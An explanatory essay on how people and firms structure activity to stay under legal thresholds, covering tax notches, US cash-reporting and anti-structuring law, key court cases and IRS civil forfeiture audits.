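# Structuring around reporting thresholds, and the rules meant to stop it

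## What is structuring, and why do bright lines invite it?

Structuring means arranging an activity, usually by splitting it into parts, so that no part crosses a fixed threshold at which a duty begins. The word comes from US law, which requires banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 and makes it an offence for a customer to break up a deposit to prevent the report. People and firms can do the same wherever a duty depends on a number. An employer can run two small companies instead of one large one, a family can buy two small flats instead of one big one, and an artificial intelligence (AI) developer may have comparable options when its duties start at a given amount of computation. Depending on the rule, structuring can be a crime, ordinary planning, or a matter of legal dispute.

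### The parts of a threshold

Suppose an airline lets passengers check in as many suitcases as they like but charges $50 for any suitcase over 20 kg. Twenty kilograms is the *threshold*, or bright line, which is the fixed number at which a duty begins, here the duty to pay. Weight is the *counted quantity*, which is whatever the threshold measures. The suitcase is the *counting unit*, the thing that gets weighed. The airline could have chosen a different unit, such as everything one passenger brings or everything a family brings. A passenger who spreads 26 kg of clothes over two suitcases to avoid the fee is *structuring*. She can do this only because the airline weighs each suitcase separately instead of adding up all her luggage.

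The airline can respond in two obvious ways. One is an *aggregation rule*, which adds separate parts together before comparing the total with the threshold, so staff weigh all of a passenger's suitcases at once. The other is an *anti-evasion clause*, which disregards or punishes an arrangement because of its purpose, so staff charge the fee anyway if the passenger packed the second suitcase only to escape it. Staff need only a scale to apply the aggregation rule, but to apply the anti-evasion clause they must establish why the passenger packed as she did, which is much harder at a check-in desk.

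The $50 fee is also a *notch*, or cliff, which is a threshold where the total burden jumps. A 20 kg suitcase costs nothing and a 20.1 kg suitcase costs $50. If the airline instead charged $5 for each kilogram above 20, the threshold would be a *kink*, where each further unit costs more but the total does not jump. The 20.1 kg suitcase would then cost 50 cents. *Bunching* (Kleven 2016) describes a kink as a break in the slope of the choices open to a person and a notch as a break in their level.

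A notch can make a tiny change absurdly expensive. The tax scholar Shaviro (2010) imagined a 10% tax on all the income of anyone who earns $100,000 or more. Someone who had earned $99,999.99 would owe $10,000 after earning one more cent. If lawmakers instead exempted everyone's first $100,000, that cent would be untaxed and the tax on the next would be a tenth of a cent. Shaviro conceded that his example might sound silly, but real tax codes contain milder versions. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013), a survey of such jumps in tax law, describes the US Saver's Credit, which gives a married couple with an income of $30,000 a credit of 50% on up to $2,000 of retirement savings. At $30,001 the rate drops to 20%, so the extra dollar of income can cost the couple $600.

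Reporting duties tend to be notches for a simple reason, which is that a firm either files the report or does not.

### Why lawmakers use them anyway

A legislature that wanted to avoid cliffs could leave out the numerical threshold. It could require every bank "large enough to endanger other banks" to take precautions, and let a regulator or court decide later which banks those were. Lawyers call this kind of command a standard, and the version with a number a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by timing. Officials settle what a rule requires before people act, and what a standard requires afterwards, when they judge what somebody did.

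Kaplow compares rules and standards mostly by who has to gather information, and how often. With a rule, lawmakers find out once roughly which sizes are dangerous and write the answer down. With a standard, each firm has to guess the answer or pay a lawyer to guess it, and each court has to work it out again. A rule is therefore worth drafting when the same question comes up thousands of times, while a standard suits situations that are rare or that differ a lot from one another. Firms are also more likely to do what lawmakers intended if they can find out cheaply what that is.

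US banking shows the appeal of bright lines. The country had over 5,000 banks at the end of 2020, and lawmakers have tied dozens of duties to the value of a bank's assets. In *Over the Line*, a report for the research service of the US Congress, Labonte and Perkins (2021) point out that a single bright line makes it clear whether a bank qualifies for lighter treatment, without complex analysis by the bank or its regulator. Two banks of the same size also get the same answer, whichever official handles the file. Labonte and Perkins add a less obvious advantage, which is that a single criterion gives a bank only one way to rearrange itself to qualify, rather than the several it would have under multiple complicated criteria. A single criterion does seem to leave fewer ways to qualify, but one can be enough if it is cheap.

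However, any single number is a poor fit for a rule's purpose. Labonte and Perkins note that small banks do tend to trade less, hold fewer derivatives and employ fewer people who can deal with paperwork, so size is a fair proxy for several things at once. But size often doesn't measure what justified the lighter treatment, so a threshold based on size alone will burden some harmless large banks and spare some risky small ones. If lawmakers want to spare banks that simply take deposits and make loans, they could use the share of loans and deposits on the balance sheet instead.

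A bright line fits crudely because it is simple, not because it is a rule. Kaplow's article separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from whether officials fix its content before or after people act, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) does the same. A rule can be detailed. Labonte and Perkins sketch one that would exempt every bank below $10 billion in assets, and also any larger bank that keeps its trading assets under 5% of the total and its capital at 9% or more on a standard measure. Banks would still know all of these numbers in advance. A bright line is both simple and fixed in advance, and both features help anyone who wants to avoid the duty. A firm can plan around the number because it is public, and has only one quantity to manage.

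In Slemrod's analysis, tax notches leave people worse off than smoother schedules would, unless one counts the cost of administration or the benefit of a rule that people notice. Those are large exceptions. He observes that lawmakers often seem to choose notches precisely because a single jump stands out and is easier for taxpayers to understand than a rate that keeps changing.

### Holding back, splitting and relabelling

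The passenger with 26 kg of clothes can avoid the fee in several ways. She can leave 6 kg at home, pack a second suitcase, wear three jumpers and a coat onto the plane so that their weight doesn't count as luggage, or hold up a corner of the suitcase while it is on the scale. All of these produce a reading of 20 kg or less, but they have rather different consequences.

*Holding back* means staying under the threshold by doing less. Labonte and Perkins give the example of a bank with $9.9 billion in assets that would be most profitable and serve its customers best at $10.1 billion. Further duties begin at $10 billion, so the bank stays below that size, and some borrowers do not get loans that would have made economic sense.

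*Splitting* divides the same total activity among more counting units. Slemrod gives an example from Jerusalem, where in 2010 the yearly property tax in one zone was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 shekels for larger ones. The higher rate applied to the whole floor area, so going just over the limit added about 1,682 shekels to the yearly bill. By Slemrod's account, some people bought two adjacent flats below the limit and knocked down the wall between them. A family that joined two flats of 100 square metres would pay about 2,800 shekels a year less than for a single flat of 200. Slemrod presents the story as hearsay, so it illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how common the practice was.

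*Relabelling* means changing the description of an activity, or just enough of its features, so that it falls outside the count. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back. Indonesia taxed motorcycles lightly, and a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers appeared. Slemrod takes both examples from earlier work. Such cases are common enough that *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2015) builds a theory of where to draw tax lines when manufacturers can invent products to suit them. People can relabel income too. Pakistan taxed people as wage earners, at much lower rates, if less than half of their income came from self-employment. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied the country's tax records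 for 2006 to 2008 and found a surplus of taxpayers whose declared self-employment share was just below half.

*Misreporting*, like relabelling, leaves the activity unchanged, but the person knowingly files a false description of it. An outsider can find it hard to distinguish from holding back, since both put a number just under the line on a form. Kleven and Waseem tried to separate the two for Pakistani wage earners by comparing the income people declared with the wages their employers had reported. They concluded that about two-thirds of the response to the tax jumps was real and the rest came from reporting.

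The distinction between holding back and splitting probably matters more to a lawmaker. If a duty exists because large things are dangerous, a firm that holds back is at least smaller, while one that splits on paper may be as dangerous as before but now looks to the regulator like two small firms.

### Avoidance and evasion

Lawyers usually call it avoidance when someone arranges her affairs so that a duty does not arise and is truthful about the arrangement. It is evasion when the duty does arise and she hides the facts that triggered it. Holding back is the clearest case of avoidance, while misreporting is evasion. Splitting and relabelling are lawful by default, but lawmakers can make them unlawful with an aggregation rule or an anti-evasion clause, as they have done for cash.

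The default has old authority behind it in the United States. According to the summary printed with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916), a line drawn by statute has no middle ground, and someone whose case is on the permitted side is "none the worse legally". The taxpayer's side still lost. A donor had signed stocks and bonds over to a trustee in another state while keeping the income for life and control over who would receive the property. The Court held that this did not amount to a transfer, and it let the donor's state levy its inheritance tax on the whole fund. So a person may go right up to the line but must actually be on the permitted side, and a deed that leaves the donor with the income and control may not be enough.

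Economists use "avoidance" a little differently. Slemrod uses it for efforts to cut a tax bill without much changing what people consume, so it includes the knocked-through flat but not a decision to live in a smaller one.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm earns 10 a year for each unit of size, after all its other costs. A duty that costs 150 a year applies to any firm above size 100. Splitting a firm in two costs 60 a year, for expenses such as a second set of accounts and a second board. A firm's natural size is the size it would reach without the duty.

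Leave splitting aside for the moment. A firm of natural size *n* that grows to its full size and complies with the duty earns 10*n* − 150. If it stops at 100 it earns 1,000. Stopping is better whenever

10*n* − 150 < 1,000, that is, whenever *n* < 115.

A firm of natural size 110, for instance, would have 950 left if it grew and complied, but 1,000 if it stopped at the line. At 115 the two choices are equal, and above 115 the firm does better to grow and comply. Holding back therefore makes sense only in a band 15 units wide, which is the cost of the duty divided by what one unit earns.

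Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, call the corresponding band in an income tax a region of strictly dominated choice. A taxpayer inside it could work less and keep more money by reducing their income to the line, so nobody should be there, whatever their preferences. In their model, some people slightly above the band also move down to the line, because working less saves them effort. Real firms above the band are likely to do the same, because their last units of size usually earn less than their first, so the figure of 115 is probably too low.

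Many people who would gain from staying below a threshold don't do so. In the Pakistani records, about 90% of the wage earners inside such bands did not respond to the jump in tax, and neither did 50 to 80% of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem point to inattention, misunderstanding of the tax and the difficulty of changing one's income.

If firms can split, they have a third option. A firm of natural size 145 would lose 450 by giving up 45 units to stay below the threshold, while complying would cost it 150. Splitting into two firms of 72 and 73 would cost 60, and the two firms would keep all 145 units while each stayed below the threshold.

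| Natural size | Cost of holding back to 100 | Cost of complying | Cost of splitting in two | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 40 | 150 | 60 | Holding back |
| 112 | 120 | 150 | 60 | Splitting |
| 145 | 450 | 150 | 60 | Splitting |
| 190 | 900 | 150 | 60 | Splitting |

The cost of holding back grows with every unit the firm gives up, while the cost of splitting stays at 60. Holding back is the cheapest choice only up to size 106. From there to 200, splitting is cheaper. Above 200, at least one of the two halves would cross the line again, although a firm of up to 209 could still save money by splitting and trimming down to two firms of 100. If splitting cost more than 150, no firm would do it. At 60, even firms far above the line gain from splitting, though they would never gain from holding back alone. A regulator who looked for avoidance only among firms of natural size 100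 to 115 would therefore miss every firm between 115 and 209.

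## How does US law catch cash deposits split to stay under $10,000?

US law requires banks to add related cash deposits together, prohibits customers from splitting deposits to evade reporting, and requires banks to report customers they suspect of doing so. Without these rules, the $10,000 threshold would catch mainly people who didn't know about it or didn't mind a report, because splitting a cash deposit takes only another trip to the bank.

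### The report

In the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, Congress told the Treasury to demand reports that would be highly useful to investigators, but did not set a dollar threshold. The Treasury chose $10,000 in a 1972 regulation and has never changed it, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

A bank that takes in or pays out more than $10,000 in cash for someone in a day must file a *currency transaction report*, which identifies the person who handled the cash and the person they handled it for. Casinos and money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, currency exchanges and money transmitters, must file too. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose database police and prosecutors can search. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026)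 counts 21.5 million currency transaction reports for that year. Most describe lawful business, such as a petrol station depositing more than $10,000 in weekend takings.

### Adding up the day

In 1987 the Treasury began requiring banks to combine related transactions because customers were splitting transactions to avoid reports. The aggregation rule, 31 CFR 1010.313, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's US branches count as a single institution. Cash deposited at night, on a weekend or on a holiday counts toward the next business day, so deposits of $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday count as $12,000 on Monday. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day has not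 exceeded the threshold.

The rule applies only if the bank knows the deposits are connected. If two employees each deposit $6,000 into their employer's account, the bank can connect the deposits through the account. If one man deposits $4,000 into each of three relatives' accounts, the bank can connect the deposits, which total $12,000, only if a teller asked for his name. When GAO interviewed banks, some said they identified everyone who handed over cash, others began at low amounts such as $500, and three large banks did not collect this information below $10,000. One bank might therefore report the man's three deposits while another would not.

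Banks told GAO that aggregation was one of the hardest requirements to meet. One large bank described reports that named more than 750 parties. Officials at two federal agencies said that large combined reports could mix unrelated transactions, making it difficult for investigators to trace the money.

### A case with $27,000

Suppose a woman sells a van for $27,000 in cash and wants to keep the government from finding out. If she deposits it all at once, her bank files a report. If she deposits $9,000 at each of three branches on the same day, the bank adds up the deposits and still files a report. But if she spreads the deposits over three days or three different banks, no bank receives more than $9,000 in a day.

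| How she deposits the $27,000 | Most that one bank receives in a day | Is a currency transaction report due? | Is it an offence if she meant to avoid a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | $27,000 | Yes | Does not arise |
| Three branches of one bank, one day | $27,000 | Yes, if the bank knows the deposits are hers | Yes |
| One bank, three days | $9,000 | No | Yes |
| Three banks, one day | $9,000 | No | Yes |

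A wider aggregation rule would still have limits. If banks added up cash over a week, a depositor could spread her deposits over three weeks. A longer period would also catch more shops that simply take a lot of small payments. Adding up cash across banks would require someone to collect records of everyone's deposits in one place, including the small ones. An offence that depends on the depositor's purpose can cover deposits made over any period and at any number of banks, without a shared record.

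Congress created the offence of structuring in October 1986, shortly before the 1987 rule. The offence covers cases that a daily total at one bank would miss.

### The definition and the offence

Another regulation, 31 CFR 1010.100(xx), defines structuring. The bank examiners' manual from the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, quotes its main clause. A person structures a transaction if, alone or with others, they carry out or attempt one or more cash transactions in order to evade the reporting requirements. The transactions can be in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, and "in any manner". The full text, reprinted on the website QuickCEN, adds that the cash need not exceed $10,000 at any single institution on any single day.

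That wording covers more than splitting. If the woman deposited $9,000 and kept the other $18,000 in a drawer to avoid a report, she would still seem to fit the definition, even though she made only one small deposit. A firm that deliberately stays below a size threshold is usually within its rights, but a cash customer who keeps a deposit below the reporting threshold to avoid a report may be committing a crime.

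The crime itself is in section 5324 of title 31, the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It forbids three things when somebody does them to evade a report:

- causing a financial institution not to file a required report;
- causing it to file one with a material omission or misstatement;
- structuring a transaction, or helping someone else to do so.

The law also covers attempts, so the woman who visited three branches in one day broke it if she hoped to prevent a report, even though the bank added up her deposits and filed one. Giving the teller a false name would fall under the ban on misstatements. Similar clauses cover the reports that ordinary businesses file on large cash payments and the reports on money carried across the US border.

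The maximum sentence for structuring is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another federal law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The cash does not have to come from a crime. According to a Justice Department manual, prosecutors since 1994 have had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report.

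According to an older IRS manual, the definition of structuring deliberately covers several days and several institutions, but was not meant to expand banks' duty to file currency transaction reports. In the three-day and three-bank cases, the customer can therefore be guilty even though each bank correctly filed no report, so the government needs some other way to find out about her.

### Reports based on suspicion

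The *suspicious activity report*, which Congress authorised in 1992, covers some split deposits that the currency transaction report does not. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a published reply to a question about this duty, explains that a bank must file if transactions add up to at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the Bank Secrecy Act. FinCEN gives the example of $9,900 deposits on several days, which need no currency transaction report but are structuring if the customer meant to avoid one.

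A bank that suspects structuring must file a suspicious activity report, but it has discretion over how closely it monitors deposits and what it finds suspicious. FinCEN expects monitoring to match the bank's own risks and rejects a "one size fits all" system, so two banks could reasonably disagree about whether the same three deposits are suspicious.

Structuring is probably hardest to catch when the deposits are split across banks. A bank that receives $9,000 in cash from the same customer on three consecutive days has a good chance of noticing, but if the customer uses three banks, each sees only one unremarkable deposit. US law lets banks that register for the purpose share information about possible money laundering, and FinCEN counted more than 7,200 registered institutions in fiscal year 2025. But only about 65,000 of that year's 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, less than 2%,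 mentioned such sharing.

GAO found more than 900,000 mentions of structuring in suspicious activity reports in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. These reports record suspicions, so the figure doesn't measure how many people were structuring. Some customers may only have wanted privacy. Bank staff told GAO that customers who seem uncomfortable about giving personal details sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it up, and the bank may then have to send the government a more damaging report than the one the customer wanted to avoid.

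Many investigators told GAO that criminals know about the $10,000 threshold and change their behaviour to avoid it, which makes them easier to detect in other ways. If so, the threshold is useful even when nobody crosses it, because a launderer must either trigger a report or split the cash into a pattern of deposits that a bank may notice.

### A lower line near the border

Section 5326 also allows the Treasury to order financial institutions in a particular area to report smaller transactions if it has reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to carry out the law or prevent evasion. Such a *geographic targeting order* lasts up to 180 days. Since early 2025, FinCEN has issued a series of them for money services businesses near the Mexican border, which it says face a heightened risk of handling drug cartels' cash.

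The March 2025 order set the threshold at $200. Greenberg Traurig's *Deadline Quickly Approaching for Newly Covered MSBs* (2025) reports that FinCEN raised it to $1,000 in September 2025. The latest version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), took effect on 3 September 2026 and covers cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 inclusive. It applies in parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico and runs until 1 March 2027, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026).

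The $1,000 reporting threshold in FinCEN's geographic targeting orders gives people a new reason to split transactions. Section 5324 covers these orders too, so someone in a covered part of El Paso who sends $1,800 as two payments of $900 to avoid a report commits the same offence as someone who splits cash deposits to stay under $10,000. FinCEN also encourages businesses to report customers who appear to be avoiding the $1,000 threshold.

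The $200 order showed how quickly a low reporting threshold becomes burdensome. The owner of a small cheque-cashing and money-transfer business in San Diego sued over it, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Blocks FinCEN's Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026). She said the order covered about 99% of her monthly transactions and would add 14 to 17 hours of paperwork a day, and that she lost more than half her customers in the one week it applied to her. These are a litigant's figures, but a $200 threshold would obviously catch a lot of ordinary pay cheques.

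In July 2026 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a block on enforcing that order. The majority thought FinCEN had probably made a general rule without the required public consultation, because the order applied to every such business in an area rather than to named ones. The majority also found that FinCEN had probably failed to consider the cost of compliance.

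The ruling did not concern the $1,000 order, but a challenger could make the same argument about any order that covers a whole area. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026) shows that the previous version, from March 2026, also covered parts of Arizona and California, which the September version leaves out. The court's decision may be the reason, because Arizona and California are in the Ninth Circuit while Texas and New Mexico are not.

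### Should the $10,000 line move?

GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023. If the reporting threshold had kept pace with inflation, it would have eliminated at least 90% of currency transaction reports in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have eliminated 65% of those filed in 2023. Estimates of the cost of each report vary widely. GAO derived an average of about $3.40 from FinCEN's estimates, while several banks and credit unions put it at between $10 and $81. At those rates, the 21.5 million reports filed in 2025 would have cost between roughly $73 million and $1.7 billion.

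GAO found that by the end of fiscal year 2023, law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open or download 5.4% of the 167 million currency transaction reports filed since fiscal year 2014. Critics of the $10,000 threshold often cite this figure, but it excludes searches on the agencies' internal systems, where they do much of this work. When GAO included most of those systems for 2023 alone, it found that agencies had accessed under 3% of the same reports during that year.

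Access also differs from use. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none, or get what she needs from a page of search results without opening any. A database can be worth having even if nobody opens most of its records, since nobody knows in advance whose name will matter. The low figure is a good reason to ask which reports could be dropped, but it doesn't show that 95% of them are useless.

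GAO's data suggest that dollar amount is a rather poor way to choose among reports. In 2023, agencies accessed about 3.4% of reports for more than $50,000 and 2.2% of those for smaller amounts. The type of business mattered more. Agencies accessed almost 10% of recent reports from money services businesses, under 3% of those from banks and credit unions, and 1.5% of reports that named a petrol station.

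Wider exemptions for established petrol stations and restaurants might eliminate many unread reports while hindering investigators less than raising the $10,000 threshold would. Officials from three federal investigative agencies told GAO they would support such exemptions. Banks can already exempt some customers, but larger banks seldom do because they find using the exemptions more trouble than filing the reports.

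Most investigators want to keep the threshold at $10,000. In GAO's survey of agencies with direct access to currency transaction reports, an estimated 76% thought that raising it would hurt their ability to fight crime. IRS-CI, the US tax authority's criminal investigators, has published the most detailed case for keeping it. The IRS (2026) reports that in almost half of the investigations IRS-CI opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject had a currency transaction report under $20,000. The median report in its investigations was for about $12,000. In two-thirds of the investigations, the main subject had at least one report, and in 89% of those, the bank had produced at least one by adding up several transactions.

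These numbers show that a $20,000 threshold would remove records investigators now have, but not that small reports are especially revealing. About 65% of all reports filed in 2023 were for $20,000 or less, so a random sample of reports might also have a median near $12,000. A suspect with a small report may also have a large one, or a suspicious activity report. An estimated 64% of the agencies in GAO's survey said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports other than those about structuring.

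The reports also rarely start an investigation. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of IRS-CI investigations began with any filing under the Act, and 9.2% of those began with a currency transaction report, which is about 1% of all investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes the same point but mistakenly gives 9.2% as the share of tax investigations that began with a currency transaction report. Investigators seem to use the reports mainly to build cases they have already opened.

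A higher threshold would change who has a reason to split deposits as well as who gets reported. At $20,000, the woman with $27,000 could avoid a report with two deposits instead of three. At $73,000, she could deposit everything at once without giving anyone grounds to suspect structuring. That would spare many honest people a report, but investigators would lose the pattern of split deposits that now exposes some criminals. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency that works on money laundering, also told GAO they worried that a higher threshold would make it harder to prove a suspect knew about it.

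Congress required the Treasury to review the thresholds and report by January 2022, but the Treasury missed the deadline. FinCEN agreed with GAO's recommendations to simplify aggregation and reduce the number of unused reports, although GAO still lists both as open. FinCEN's April 2026 proposed rule on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes does not change the reports, as Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) notes.

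Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee on 15 September 2026 that his department was working on increases to reporting thresholds. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* quotes him as saying that the increases would be "based on customer tenure", meaning how long a bank has known the customer. A shop that had used the same bank for twenty years might then have a higher threshold than someone who opened an account last month. This could eliminate many routine reports, but it would also make an old account more valuable to anyone who wanted to deposit cash without a report.

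## When does staying under a line become an offence, and who is caught by mistake?

Suppose a shopkeeper takes in $9,000 in cash a day and deposits it every evening because her insurance covers no more than $10,000 of cash on the premises. After five days, her bank has a record of five deposits just below the reporting threshold. A man who wants to hide $45,000 in cash from the government could produce the same record. Under US law he is committing a crime and she is not, because the offence depends on why someone splits a deposit. Prosecutors have to prove that reason, and the Supreme Court and Congress have disagreed about how much they should have to prove.

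### Ratzlaf's cheques

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a blackjack debt of $160,000 at a casino in Reno, Nevada, which gave him a week to pay. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), he came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, but could accept a cashier's cheque (one that a bank draws on its own funds) without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought a cheque for less than $10,000 at each one.

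At the time, one section of the law banned structuring "for the purpose of evading" a report, and another set the punishment for anyone "willfully violating" the ban. Ratzlaf admitted he had split the cash to avoid the banks' reports, but argued the government also had to prove he knew that doing so was illegal. The trial judge told the jury the government didn't have to prove this, and the jury convicted him.

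The Supreme Court reversed the judgment by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that the ban already required a purpose to evade, so the word "willfully" must also require knowledge that structuring was unlawful. She rejected the government's claim that ordinary people don't structure innocently. A business owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. Ginsburg also cited an 1873 decision in which the Court had said that a man who owed $20 could lawfully avoid a two-cent tax on cheques for $20 or more by paying with two cheques for $10.

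Justice Blackmun's dissent began from the general rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He argued that anyone who sets out to evade a bank's report already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, and so has had fair warning. He thought the comparison with tax planning failed because Congress had specifically banned splitting cash, and because a structured deposit denies the government all the information the rule exists to collect. He also predicted that proving knowledge of illegality would be "difficult or impossible in most cases". Ginsburg replied that juries could infer that knowledge from what defendants did.

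According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because agents had gathered no evidence of what the defendants knew about the law, and people already convicted flooded the courts with petitions. But some convictions survived. In *United States v. Simon* (1996), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld the conviction of a licensed stockbroker who had deposited more than $130,000 in 14 parts within eight days, deciding that a jury could infer he knew this was illegal. A jury might hesitate to infer the same about someone who works outside finance, such as a farmer.

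Congress sided with the dissent within the year. It removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring, effective 23 September 1994, by giving the offence a separate penalty clause that omits it.

### What prosecutors must prove now

Since then, prosecutors have had to prove that the defendant structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement (*United States v. MacPherson*, Second Circuit, 2005).

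William MacPherson was a New York police officer who also rented out property. Over four months he made 32 cash deposits totalling $258,100, none above $10,000. On six days he deposited $9,000 at each of three banks. The government suggested that he was keeping the cash out of reach of someone suing him for $2.5 million over an injury at one of his properties. It didn't claim that the money came from a crime. The government had no direct evidence that he knew about the reporting rule, and the trial judge set aside the jury's guilty verdict.

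The appeals court restored the guilty verdict. MacPherson apparently had the cash already and could have deposited it in one trip, so a jury could reasonably conclude that he made 32 deposits to avoid reports. His bank had also filed reports on four large withdrawals he made earlier. A manager testified that she normally filled in the form with the customer sitting across the desk, so he could have learned of the rule that way.

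The same reasoning should protect the shopkeeper. She takes in $9,000 in cash a day, so she never has a lump sum to split. But this helps her only if someone looks at her takings as well as her bank statement.

### Three ways to write the offence

Lawmakers could punish the pattern of deposits alone, the pattern together with a purpose to evade, or only evasion by people who know it is illegal. The second is current law, and the third is how the Court read the earlier law in *Ratzlaf*. The table compares the shopkeeper, the woman who sold her van for $27,000, and a money launderer who knows the law well. Unlike the shopkeeper, the other two want to avoid a report. The woman wants privacy, and in this version she knows about the report but not that splitting deposits is a crime.

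| What the law punishes | Shopkeeper with the insurance limit | Van seller who wants privacy | Launderer who knows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern alone | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty, unless he avoids the pattern |
| The pattern and a purpose to evade | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| A purpose to evade and knowledge of illegality | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty, if prosecutors can prove what he knew |

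If the law punished the deposit pattern alone, offences would be easy to prove, since investigators would need only bank records. But the law would make criminals of many shopkeepers, and it would miss a launderer who deposits irregular amounts such as $3,100 and $5,700. Defining the pattern broadly enough to catch that launderer would cover even more shops.

Requiring a purpose to evade clears the shopkeeper, at least in principle, but it still catches people whose reasons seem harmless. The defendant in *United States v. Beidler*, a 1997 appeal, admitted that he had divided cash to avoid a report, but said he was worried about small-town gossip and didn't know that splitting was illegal. Under the present test, his admission would be close to a full confession. A person can also have two reasons at once. If the shopkeeper is insured only up to $10,000 and is also glad to avoid the paperwork,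 a jury would have to decide what her purpose was. Even the justices disagreed about Ginsburg's business owner with her two weekly deposits. The government accepted that it could prosecute her, while Blackmun doubted that a person with legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits was structuring at all.

Requiring knowledge of illegality protects the van seller, but also anyone who can plausibly claim not to have known the law. The government could weaken that excuse by telling people about the ban on structuring. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks notify cash customers of it, but withdrew the proposal the following year. Such notices might also have led people like the van seller to let the bank file its report.

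### Taking the money first

In *civil forfeiture*, the government sues to keep property connected with an offence, and it doesn't have to convict the owner or even charge her. Unlike a criminal defendant, the owner may lose her money before she can explain herself, because a judge can approve a seizure if there is probable cause to believe that the cash was structured. To keep the money, the government must show that structuring is more likely than not. *Ratzlaf* didn't protect these owners because, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted, Congress had never made wilfulness a condition of forfeiture.

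In February 2012 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized the entire bank account of Randy and Karen Sowers's dairy farm, which held $62,936.04. According to the couple's petition for the money's return, published by the Institute for Justice (2015), a law firm that campaigns against forfeiture, the IRS acted because they had deposited cash from farmers' markets in amounts under $10,000. The Institute for Justice (2019) later said that Randy Sowers never faced criminal charges and recovered the money only after years of legal proceedings and national press coverage. This account comes from the family's lawyers, but a government audit found that such cases were common.

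The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, published the audit as *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). Auditors drew a random sample from 431 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had made civil seizures mainly for structuring. They reviewed 301 and could determine the source of the money in 278. In 252 of those, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any illegal activity besides the alleged structuring. The IRS had established tax violations in only 21 of the 252. In the other 231 cases, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

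The 91% is a share of cases, not dollars, and it doesn't mean that 91% of people who structure have clean money. TIGTA looked at seizures based mainly on structuring, so the sample would leave out cases where agents found drug money and seized it for that reason. The Daily Signal cites an Institute for Justice count of 2,500 IRS cases from 2005 to 2012, and structuring was the only allegation in just a third of them.

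TIGTA's findings on how agents judged purpose help show who gets caught by mistake. It examined warrant applications or similar documents for 235 investigations. Of these, 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. The shopkeeper's deposits match both patterns. Only six of the 235 showed any sign that agents had interviewed the owner before the seizure. The IRS explained that an early interview would give owners a chance to move the money, which is a fair concern, and TIGTA didn't argue that agents should always interview owners first. But skipping the interview meant that judges approved seizures without hearing why the owner had made the deposits.

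When agents did interview owners, 54 out of 229 gave what TIGTA considered reasonable explanations that agents could have checked, including insurance limits like the shopkeeper's. TIGTA found evidence that agents had considered or verified the explanation in only 11 of those cases. Another 59 owners said they did not know that a large cash transaction required a form. If that was true, they could not have been structuring, even if their deposits looked suspicious.

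Of the 229 owners, 141 knew about the form and admitted keeping transactions under $10,000 on purpose. Some may have had an innocent reason, but many had probably broken the law as it stands. Thirty more owners gave reasons such as personal safety, advice from bank staff or the "hassle" of filling in forms. TIGTA counted these as reasonable explanations, but avoiding a report because the form is a nuisance arguably still evades the reporting requirement.

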